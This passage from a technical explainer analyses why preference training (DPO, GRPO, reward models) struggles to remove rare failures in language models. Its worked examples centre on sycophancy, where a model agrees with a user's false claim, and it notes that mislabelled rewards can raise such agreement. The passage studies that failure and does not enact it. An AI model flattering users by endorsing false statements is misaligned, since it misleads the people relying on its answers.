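Subtracting $p$ and collecting terms gives the change:

$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The failure rate falls if good responses have the larger average factor and rises if bad responses do. The size of the change depends on the gap between the two averages multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.23 for the 35% model, 0.029 for the 3% model and 0.001 for the 0.1% model. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a base model is nearly certain to behave one way, this term is close to zero and training barely shifts the behaviour.

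The term is largest at 50%, so a weak push changes a failure rate above 50% no more than it would change a rate of 50%. This helps explain one puzzle in the counselling results. Qwen2.5 confronted clients two and a half times as often as Llama, but a weak push should have changed its rate only about 1.3 times as much as Llama's.

Read on its own, the $p(1-p)$ result seems like bad news for anyone hoping to remove a rare failure. It looks quite different in terms of odds, the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. Dividing $p'$ by $1-p'$ cancels $Z$:

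$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Ideal training multiplies the odds of failure by $m_1/m_0$, and $p$ does not appear in that ratio. If failures are equally unrewarding in all three models, training divides the odds by the same number in each. The table shows the results if training divides the odds by four, and if the reward mistakenly favours agreement and training multiplies them by four instead.

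| Rate before training | Odds divided by 4 | Odds multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 11.9% | 68.3% |
| 3% | 0.77% | 11.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.40% |

The failure rate falls by 23 percentage points in the 35% model and by less than a tenth of a point in the 0.1% model. The proportional reduction, however, is larger for rarer failures: 66% from a starting rate of 35%, 74% from 3% and 75% from 0.1%. Rare failures are therefore no harder for an ideal optimiser to reduce, and the absolute change is small only because the starting rate is low.

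The other column shows an asymmetry that matters more for rare failures than for common ones. Training can lower the failure rate by at most $p$ but can raise it by up to $1-p$. For the 3% model, dividing the odds by four lowers the rate by 2.2 points, while multiplying them by four raises it by 8. With a factor of 100, training could lower the rate by at most 3 points or raise it by about 73. If a model is rarely sycophantic to begin with, preference training can reduce its sycophancy only slightly but could increase it substantially if the labels favour sycophantic responses.

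If every failing response earned the same reward, and every good response earned a fixed amount more, dividing the odds of failure by four would require a reward gap of $\beta\log 4$, which is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.14 at $\beta=0.1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers who preferred the better response only 53% of the time would produce a gap of 0.14. If they preferred it 80% of the time, the gap would be 1.39, and the exact solution at $\beta=0.1$ would divide the odds by about a million, far more than an ordinary training run does.

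Both $m_1$ and $m_0$ are averages of an exponential, so a few very high rewards can dominate them. Agreeing responses could therefore become more common even if they earned less than corrections on average, provided a few of them earned exceptionally high rewards and $\beta$ was small. When Shapira and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of several responses, reward gaps correctly predicted the direction of change. They did not test whether the size of the change follows $p(1-p)$, so that claim rests on the mathematics, which assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

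### Learning the gap from a handful of examples

Rarity limits preference training before optimisation begins, when the reward model (or DPO, which has no separate one) must learn that agreement deserves a lower reward. Shapira and colleagues note that only mixed pairs, with one agreeing and one correcting response, can create a reward gap between the two. Comparing two corrections can show which is clearer, but it doesn't lower the reward for agreement.

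Suppose labellers prefer a correction to an agreeing response 80% of the time, and the developer collects one comparison from each mixed prompt. With the 968 comparisons from the 35% model, the measured preference will nearly always fall between 77% and 83%. With the 216 from the 3% model, it will usually fall between 75% and 85%, which is still precise enough to learn from. With eight comparisons from the 0.1% model, there is a 17% chance that the labellers prefer the correction every time, which makes the best-fitting gap infinite. There is also a 6% chance that they prefer agreement at least half the time, which makes the best-fitting gap zero or puts it in the wrong direction.

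The eight pairs also make up less than 1% of the training set if the other 992 prompts supply pairs about padding or tone. A reward model trained mostly on those other pairs to favor brief, warm answers might well give "Yes, that's right!" a high score.

This argument is weak in one respect, because it treats the reward as a table in which every response has its own independent entry, as the theory of Shapira and colleagues does. A neural network generalises, so it may learn to disfavour agreement from pairs about honesty in general, or from pairs that show no agreement at all. A later part of this subject covers such cases. Eight examples may also be plenty if the model already represents the difference clearly. The calculation shows how little direct evidence a rare failure leaves in the data, and a model that changes anyway must be learning from something else.

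### Vanishing gradients in online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning might seem to avoid the shortage, because the model keeps producing fresh responses throughout training and will fail sooner or later. The low failure rate returns in a different form, as a weak gradient. (The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's parameters.)

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on its size. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the average reward that a model with parameters $\theta$ earns on prompt $x$. Then

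$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\;\le\;6\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\Big(\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{2/3}$$

The left side is the size of the gradient for that prompt. On the right, $L_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. If the model's likely responses all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low. Razin and colleagues proved a matching result for PPO, a widely used algorithm for RLHF.

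If a response earns 0 for agreeing with the user and 1 otherwise, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.48, 0.17 and 0.03 for the models with failure rates of 35%, 3% and 0.1%. The theorem's ceiling on the gradient is 2 times lower at 3% than at 35%, and 6 times lower at 0.1%. The gradient itself can shrink much faster than its ceiling. In the simplest possible model, whose only parameter is the log-odds of agreement, the gradient is exactly $p(1-p)$, which is 8 times smaller at 3% than at 35%, and 228 times smaller at 0.1%.

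This fits with the odds result above. The ideal solution is as far away in log-odds for a rare failure as for a common one, but the gradient toward it is much smaller, so a training run of ordinary length may end before reaching it. A developer can increase the gradient by increasing the penalty, but this only helps once the model produces the failure, because training can't penalize a response that the model never samples.

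The theorem applies to the total reward. If the reward also covers clarity and tone, the 0.1% model's responses will still differ in reward and the gradient will be sizable, but almost none of it will concern agreement.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, both small and now very old. In three of the datasets, many prompts had poor rewards with almost no variation between responses, and reinforcement learning did little for them. Supervised fine-tuning, whose gradient does not depend on variation in the model's own responses, improved them more. Higher learning rates and other common adjustments were not enough to fix this.

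### When every sample gets the same score

The effect is starkest in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning that does without a separate network for predicting rewards. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to a prompt and scores each one against the rest of its group. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all eight responses politely correct the user and earn 1, the average is 1, every numerator is zero, and so is every advantage. The proof in *BV-Blend* (2026) covers the usual implementation, which adds a small constant to $s$ so that the computer never divides zero by zero.

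A tied group can still affect the model slightly if the developer penalises drift from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the drift penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly kept the model close to the reference model.

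The chance of a tie is $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is one minus the probability from the pair formula. With groups of eight, 3% of groups tie for the model with a 35% failure rate, 78% for the 3% model and 99.2% for the 0.1% model.

GRPO partly makes up for this when a rare failure appears. In a group with seven corrections and one agreeing response, the agreeing response gets an advantage of about −2.5, whereas in an evenly split group each failure gets about −0.9. Koyluoglu proved that the absolute values of the advantages in a group add up to a fixed multiple of the spread in its rewards. By that formula, the group with a single failure has about two-thirds of the total advantage of an evenly split one. These updates are strong enough, but they are rare. Koyluoglu's longest main runs generated 32,000 responses each, and a model with a constant failure rate of 0.1% would fail about 32 times in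 such a run.

Most of the recent experiments on tied groups involve mathematics, where the rare event is usually success. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved fewer than half the problems in a standard training set, even with 32 attempts at each. They added easier problems to a set of hard ones, hoping that skills would carry over. The model improved faster at first, then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. They attribute this to a tendency to keep improving on problems where the model already earns some reward. Similarly, if a developer penalises a common and a rare failure in the same run, the model might improve mainly on the common one, but the paper's experiments do not test that.

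*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints tended to perform worse when the model failed every attempt at a larger share of problems. This is weak evidence that such ties cause harm, because a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

Koyluoglu offers a better test, with mixed results. His method predicts which problems will give varied results and samples more of those. Across ten ways of dividing up the batches, it removed between 55% and 96% of the tied groups and raised the best test accuracy from 41.6% to 42.9%; the untrained model scored 37.5%. But the share of ties removed did not predict the gain in accuracy (the correlation was about zero, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to 0.63). At one setting, the method removed 55% of the ties, yet accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with ordinary sampling. Ties waste computing power, but removing them does not guarantee that the model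 learns more.

The formulas give the same results for rare success and rare failure, since swapping $p$ and $1-p$ changes nothing. But a model that almost never succeeds has far more to gain than one that almost never fails, unless the failure is so serious that a 0.1% failure rate is still too high.

Methods that save computing power can make the second situation worse. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a project on models for operations research, cuts the number of samples from eight to two for any problem the model answered correctly every time on its last visit, and uses the saved computing power elsewhere. This is sensible for mathematics, but for the 3% model it would reduce the chance of catching a failure on such a prompt from 22% to 6%. The same project also gives every response in an all-wrong group a negative advantage, which helps on prompts where the model always fails but not on those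 where it nearly always behaves well. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps generating until each batch is full of mixed groups. It would need about 5 groups of eight for every usable one from the 3% model, and about 125 from the 0.1% model.

### How many responses a test needs

Suppose training works and halves the failure rate. The developer still has to notice. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of test responses needed from each model, before and after training:

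$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true failure rates before and after. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five. If the failure rate halves, so that $p_2=p_1/2$, the formula simplifies to about $7.85\,(6/p_1-5)$.

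| Rate before training | Responses per model to detect a halving | Responses per model to detect odds divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 95 | 49 |
| 3% | 1,530 | 580 |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 17,400 |

Confirming that training halved the failure rate takes an afternoon's work for the 35% model, but for the 0.1% model it takes nearly a hundred thousand judged responses across the two arms. With 142 responses per model, the size of the counselling test, a developer can expect to detect a halving only if the failure rate starts at about 26% or more. A null result on a rarer failure is therefore weak evidence about whether training worked.

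Finding no failures after training can be just as uninformative. If a model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent responses is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 100 responses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 responses without a failure.

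Interpreting a test result after training also requires knowing how often the untrained model would have passed the same test. The 3% model has a 5% chance of giving 100 responses without agreeing with a user, so a clean record after training would be decent evidence of improvement. The 0.1% model has a 90% chance, so a developer who trained it and saw no failures on 100 prompts would have little evidence that the training worked.

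These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good responses, the model that fails 0.1% of the time appears to fail 1.10% of the time. After training divides its odds of failing by four, it appears to fail 1.02% of the time. That difference is too small to establish with any reasonable number of responses, and a small change in the judge's error rate between the two tests could easily hide or reverse it. People would have to check the flagged responses by hand, which is feasible because only about one response in a hundred is flagged.

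The figures also assume that responses are independent, which they aren't when failures are spread unevenly across prompts. Fifteen responses to each of 100 prompts make 1,500 responses, which looks like enough for the 3% model. But if that model always fails on 3% of prompts and never on the others, all fifteen responses to a prompt give the same result, so the developer has tested only 100 independent cases. Running both models on the same prompts removes some of the noise, but to reduce it further, the developer needs new prompts rather than more responses to the old ones.

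## What DPO does with rejected responses the model would not write

A developer who can't sample enough failures can write them by hand or have another model write them, since the DPO loss doesn't require the rejected response to come from the model in training. Such pairs produce a gradient, often a strong one, but much of its effect may be to make a very unlikely response even less likely, or to cause changes the developer didn't want.

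### The gradient from one pair

The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's log-probabilities change with $\theta$. By the chain rule, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

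The first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response and the second lowers that of the rejected one. Both have the same weight, $w$, which shrinks as the margin grows. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with a dozen related methods and finds that many of them weight the two terms differently.

Before the first update, every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of $\beta/2$, which is 0.25 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$. The formula for $w$ does not include the probability of the rejected response, so a response that the model writes one time in ten starts with the same weight as one it would never write. The counselling study's statement that a rare failure leaves "no gradient" is therefore inexact.

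The bracketed terms don't vanish for unlikely responses either. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This is 0.1 for a token with 90% probability and 0.999 for one with 0.1% probability, so the less likely token's logit gets the larger update.

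### A growing margin and unchanged text

Suppose the developer in the Great Wall example writes a rejected response that agrees with the user, and the base model gives it a probability of $10^{-30}$. Training lowers this to $10^{-40}$ and leaves the chosen response's probability unchanged.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rejected response | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
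| Margin | 0 | 23 |
| Loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.095 |
| Weight at β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Expected appearances in a billion samples | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻³¹ |

The loss has fallen by 86%. If every pair in the training set behaves this way, the pair accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin) reaches 100%. Yet the only change in the model's output is the removal of a response that nobody would ever have seen. This may have happened in the pilot with scripted counselling failures, where DPO ranked most pairs correctly but the replies stayed the same.

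At $\beta=0.1$ the pair still has 18% of its starting weight after all this. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, describes the same problem with "easy negatives", which contribute little to the loss but can produce a large, noisy gradient on the rejected side.

A probability of $10^{-30}$ is ordinary for a particular piece of text. A response of 100 tokens that each had a 50% chance has about that probability, even if the model has just written it. The failure rate is the total probability of all the failing responses the model could write, so removing any single long one makes no visible difference, whether or not the model wrote it. Preference training works only because lowering the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others, and this also causes DPO's side effects.

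### Squeezing probability into the likeliest answer

Suppose the base model starts its answer about the Great Wall with one of four words, and training can adjust each word's logit directly. If an update of size $\eta$ only pushes down the rejected word, that word's logit falls by $\eta(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is its probability. Every other word's logit rises by $\eta$ times that word's own probability, so the most likely of those other words gets the largest increase. The table shows one update with $\eta=1$.

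| First word | Before | Push down "Yes" | Push down "Actually" | Prefer "Well" to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70.0% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 61.0% |
| Actually | 20.0% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| Well | 9.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 21.3% |
| Yes | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Penalising "Yes" lowers its probability by less than a percentage point but raises the probability of "No" by 10.3 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from "Actually" and "Well", which the developer did not want to penalise. Penalising "Actually", a fairly likely word, raises the probability of "No" by 17.7 points, but 14.4 of those points come from "Actually" itself.

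In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proved for a simple classifier that training against a rejected option lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other option. The remaining options usually become less likely too, and their probabilities fall further when the rejected option was unlikely to begin with. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

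DPO pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected one down. In the last column, where "Well" is the chosen word and "Yes" the rejected one, the effects of the two pushes on the other logits cancel exactly, so "Well" gains and no squeezing occurs. But this cancellation requires both words to compete for the same position. After the first word where two real responses differ, each continues from different text, and the upward push on one no longer cancels the side effects of the downward push on the other.

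Ren and Sutherland therefore tested the effect in small language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 existing preference pairs, which the models had not written, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO the margin widened, but nearly all these responses became less probable, including the chosen ones. Probability moved instead to the tokens that the model already rated likeliest. The log-probability of the likeliest token at each position in the chosen response, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This squeezing reinforces whatever the model was already most likely to write, good or bad, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that it may explain why some models become repetitive after DPO.

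To make the rejected responses more likely before penalising them, they fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned on the chosen responses alone, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude 3. But both responses in these datasets are often reasonable answers. With harmful compliance, the same method would teach a model to comply with dangerous requests and rely on DPO to undo it.

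A less drastic approach is to weaken the downward push on a rejected response's probability only once that response has become very unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes this, arguing that pushing such a response down further brings little benefit, while many other rejected responses remain informative.

### When the chosen response loses probability

The fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They first trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one pair of answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" in lower case. When they trained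 OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and versions of "Yes" became more likely.

The reason lies in how a model stores words. Each token $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and the model computes the token's logit by multiplying this vector with its internal summary of the text so far. Training on a pair of tokens changes that summary along the difference between their two vectors. At each moment, the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to

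$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y^{+}}-W_{y^{-}}\rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. What remains may point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, they scored how similar the chosen and rejected responses were, using the model's internal representations of each. They then ran DPO on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity by this score. The more similar the pairs were, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of edits separating the two texts, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict the fall.

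At first sight, this seems to conflict with Ren and Sutherland. One analysis blames rejected responses that are too similar to the chosen ones, the other blames rejected responses that are too unlikely. An equation from Chen, Wu and colleagues accommodates both. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Under DPO, with very small steps and a single pair, the two log-probabilities change at the rates

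$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)=w\big(\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\big),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)=w\big(\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-\|g_-\|^2\big)$$

The chosen response becomes less likely if $\rho\,\|g_-\|>\|g_+\|$, where $g_+$ and $g_-$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Similar responses tend to have a large $\rho$, and a rejected response full of unlikely tokens tends to have a large $\|g_-\|$. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and the rejected gradient is three times as long as the chosen one, the rejected log-probability falls by 7.5 for every 0.5 that the chosen one falls. The margin therefore grows by 7 even though the chosen response has become less likely.

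A developer whose model seldom fails can run into both problems. Two of the model's own responses will usually both be good, and therefore similar. Preference training meant to strengthen refusals has backfired in this way, as the section on refusal describes. A scripted failure differs more from the chosen response, but its unlikely tokens cause a larger downward push.

### How much the rejected response dominates

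Since a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, lowering the rejected response's probability is often the easier way to widen the margin. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training raises the first to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0.05, the margin is 1.4. If training instead lowers the chosen probability to 0.2 and the rejected one to 0.000001, the margin is 10.8, and DPO assigns this much worse outcome a far lower loss. Their alternative loss limits how much the model can reduce its loss by making the rejected response less likely.

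Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, observed this effect in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability early in training. Once the rejected responses had a probability close to zero, the chosen ones declined too, and two responses that had never appeared in a preference pair gained probability. They argue that on-policy training delays this because the rejected responses start at a higher probability.

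Both papers also point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected probability contains a factor of $1/\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)$, which grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. This part of the argument is less convincing because training adjusts parameters, not probabilities, and a change in a very unlikely token's logit changes its probability roughly in proportion to that probability. The two factors cancel and leave the $1-\pi$ from earlier, so the rejected response can have the larger influence, but its gradient stays bounded.

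### Evidence that the chosen response does most of the work

A rejected response can dominate the gradient but contribute little to the quality of the trained model. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, the model scored 12.7 before DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Improving the chosen responses raised the score after DPO from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected responses moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5.

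They also tried drawing the rejected responses from the current model throughout training. The results were close to those of plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses, 37.6 against 35.8 on one dataset and 19.0 against 18.7 on another. There is a neat mathematical reason for this. Averaged over a model's own responses, the gradient of the log-probability is exactly zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

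At the start of training, when all pairs have the same weight, the downward pushes on the rejected responses cancel on average, leaving only the upward pushes on the chosen responses.

This cancellation depends on rejecting the model's responses indiscriminately. A developer who wants to remove a particular failure rejects only the responses that show it. If $F$ is the set of failing responses to a prompt and $p$ is their total probability, the average becomes

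$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\in F\big]=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\in F}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log p$$

Rejecting a fair sample of the model's own failures thus pushes directly against the failure rate $p$. If a developer can find enough genuine failures, DPO initially pushes at least as hard against a rare failure as against a common one. In a model whose only parameter is the log-odds of failing, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$, or 0.65, 0.97 and 0.999 at failure rates of 35%, 3% and 0.1%. In online reinforcement learning, by contrast, the gradient shrinks as failures become rarer. DPO still can't reduce the failure rate by more than $p$.

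General benchmarks might not detect such a change. The experiment on therapy dialogues with autistic children measured one common failure directly, and DPO did much better on that measure than further fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone.

Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, analysed a method that trains on a model's successes and also requires a minimum gap between the log-probabilities of successes and failures. They proved that, for tasks with a single decision, this method does at least as well as training on successes alone if the gap and the weight on successes are large enough. With a small gap, it can do worse. All the failures in their analysis come from the base model, so the proof does not cover scripted ones.

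Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tried to separate the two halves of the DPO gradient during training. They calculated whether each half of the next update at earlier checkpoints would make the finished model's responses to new prompts more or less likely. On prompts like those in training, the chosen half moved the model towards its final responses, but the rejected half did not clearly do so. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half did this early in training and the rejected half took over later.

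Removing the rejected half early, when it was pushing the model away from its final responses, lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the chosen half late. The researchers take this as a sign that each half restrains the other. They also warn against using the squeezing effect, which describes a single update, to explain a whole DPO run. Their method shows which half moves a model towards its eventual responses, but does not measure the rate of any particular failure. If the late effect of the rejected half holds generally, though, a short run might end before the rejected responses have much influence on unfamiliar prompts.

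### When a scripted failure still changes behaviour

To a first approximation, pushing down a scripted response $s$ lowers the failure rate if

$$\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s\mid x),\;\nabla_\theta\log p\big\rangle>0$$

Lowering the probability of the scripted response helps only if the resulting parameter changes also make the model's own failures less likely. The chosen response also affects $p$, which may help or hinder.

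Suppose the scripted response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ opens with "Yes", which the model uses as its first word 2% of the time, always to agree with the user. The rest of the response is in a style the model never uses. Training lowers the probability of the whole response by a factor of $10^{10}$. The margin is the same however this reduction is divided among the tokens, but the effect on the rate of agreement varies. If the entire reduction falls on the later words, the model agrees as often as before. If it is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the rate of agreement falls from 2% to 1.6%. If a factor of ten falls on "Yes" and the rest falls on later words, the rate drops to 0.2%.

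In real networks, DPO also changes the probabilities of responses outside its training data, because different responses share parameters and all the probabilities have to add up to one. Pan and colleagues present a theorem that seems to rule out such spillover. Under this theorem, DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response could not have appeared in the training data. Ren and Sutherland measured the spillover directly by having ChatGPT rephrase the chosen and rejected responses and leaving the rephrased versions out of training. During DPO, the rephrased rejected responses lost probability faster than the rephrased chosen ones, so the preference had carried over to new wordings. Both kinds still fell, so the model's output can shift towards other responses even when the preference generalises.

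They also found that fine-tuning a model on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, almost regardless of their content. The model apparently learned ChatGPT's phrasing. So if one model writes all the scripted failures and the chosen responses come from elsewhere, DPO may mainly reduce the probability of that model's style. Shared features can also change how often a model produces a failure that no pair contains, which may explain how sycophancy spread through neutral pairs.

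## Where rejected responses come from and what each source teaches

Rejected responses can come from the model being trained, a weaker model, a pool of judged responses from many models, or a model told to fail. With each source, chosen and rejected responses differ in some consistent way, and DPO can learn any such difference, including ones the developer never noticed. A source can therefore supply plenty of rejected responses but teach the model little about the failure the developer wants to remove.

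### Guessing the label from one feature

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a simple way to measure such differences. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list or agreement with a false claim, and use it to guess which response in a pair is the chosen one. If both responses have the feature or both lack it, toss a coin. When one model writes all the chosen responses and another independently writes all the rejected ones, the guess is right with probability

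$$\text{Acc}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have the feature. The table applies this to some invented figures for the Great Wall developer, whose chosen responses never agree with the user.

| Feature and source of rejected responses | Chosen | Rejected | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ordinary samples from the 3% model | 0% | 3% | 51.5% |
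| Agreement, samples from a model that agrees 35% of the time | 0% | 35% | 67.5% |
| Agreement, failures written to order | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bulleted lists, a weaker model that seldom uses them | 80% | 30% | 75% |

Agreement barely predicts which response was rejected when the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the 3% model. It is a better predictor when they come from a model that agrees more often, because they reflect that model's failure rates. But if that model also writes fewer lists than the chosen responses contain, lists may predict the label better than agreement does, and the student could learn to write lists.

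### The model's own samples

When a developer samples both responses in each pair from the model being trained, the remaining difference between them is whatever the scoring rule rewards, not who wrote them. The usual rule is to choose the highest-scoring sample and reject the lowest. One might expect this to work better with more samples, since the worst of 200 responses should be worse than the worst of five.

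In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that it often worked less well. They drew 200 responses to each prompt from four Llama and Mistral models and scored them with a reward model. They picked the responses at seven points in each prompt's score distribution and trained a model on every possible pairing of those points. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one.

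| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

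Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean worked best for all four models. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but worse results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. For the Llama instruct model, rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting a bad one, so a rejected response can improve general scores without being a failure.

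Their practical recipe chooses the best of all the samples and rejects the worst of only five. This rule gets better general scores, but when a failure is rare, it can discard most of the developer's rejected examples of that failure, a loss AlpacaEval would not detect. Suppose the reward model always gives agreeing responses the lowest scores. With the 3% model, the worst of 200 responses agrees with the user on 99.8% of prompts, but the worst of five does so on only 14%. With the 0.1% model, the figures are 18% and 0.5%.

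The scoring rule also determines which of several faults the pairs penalise. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model to propose engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement. They built 4,000 pairs from the same pool of designs using four scoring rules and kept the rest of the training the same. One rule added the feasibility and mass scores together. Another ranked designs by mass alone once they had passed a feasibility threshold. The other two used a weighted sum that gave feasibility much less influence.

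| Ranking rule | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Pairs shared with threshold rule | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.134 |
| Threshold, then mass | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.311 |
| Feasibility weighted 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 0.312 |
| Feasibility weighted 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 0.258 |

The gaps measure how much better the chosen designs were than the rejected ones on each requirement. The plain sum produced pairs that differed mainly in feasibility, so the model learned little about mass from them. The plain sum's success rate was less than half the threshold rule's. The 0.005 weight was best for picking a single good design from a batch, but it produced worse training pairs than the 0.1 weight.

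These average gaps do not reliably predict the result, though. In a second, preregistered test on programs for processing heart signals, Cieślak and Łubiński picked the weight that best balanced the two gaps, but it failed to match the threshold rule in any of three model families. On school mathematics problems, where the answer had to be correct and properly formatted, the plain sum and the threshold rule produced pairs with almost the same contrasts, and the trained models scored about the same (0.647 and 0.642).

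### A weaker model

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, from April 2024, recommended training on the model's own (on-policy) responses even when better ones are available. It also argued that sampling from the current model and lowering the probability of rejected responses are both "mode-seeking", meaning that they concentrate probability on some good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the data. Later work suggests that on-policy data is a good option, but that a model can also improve a great deal without it.

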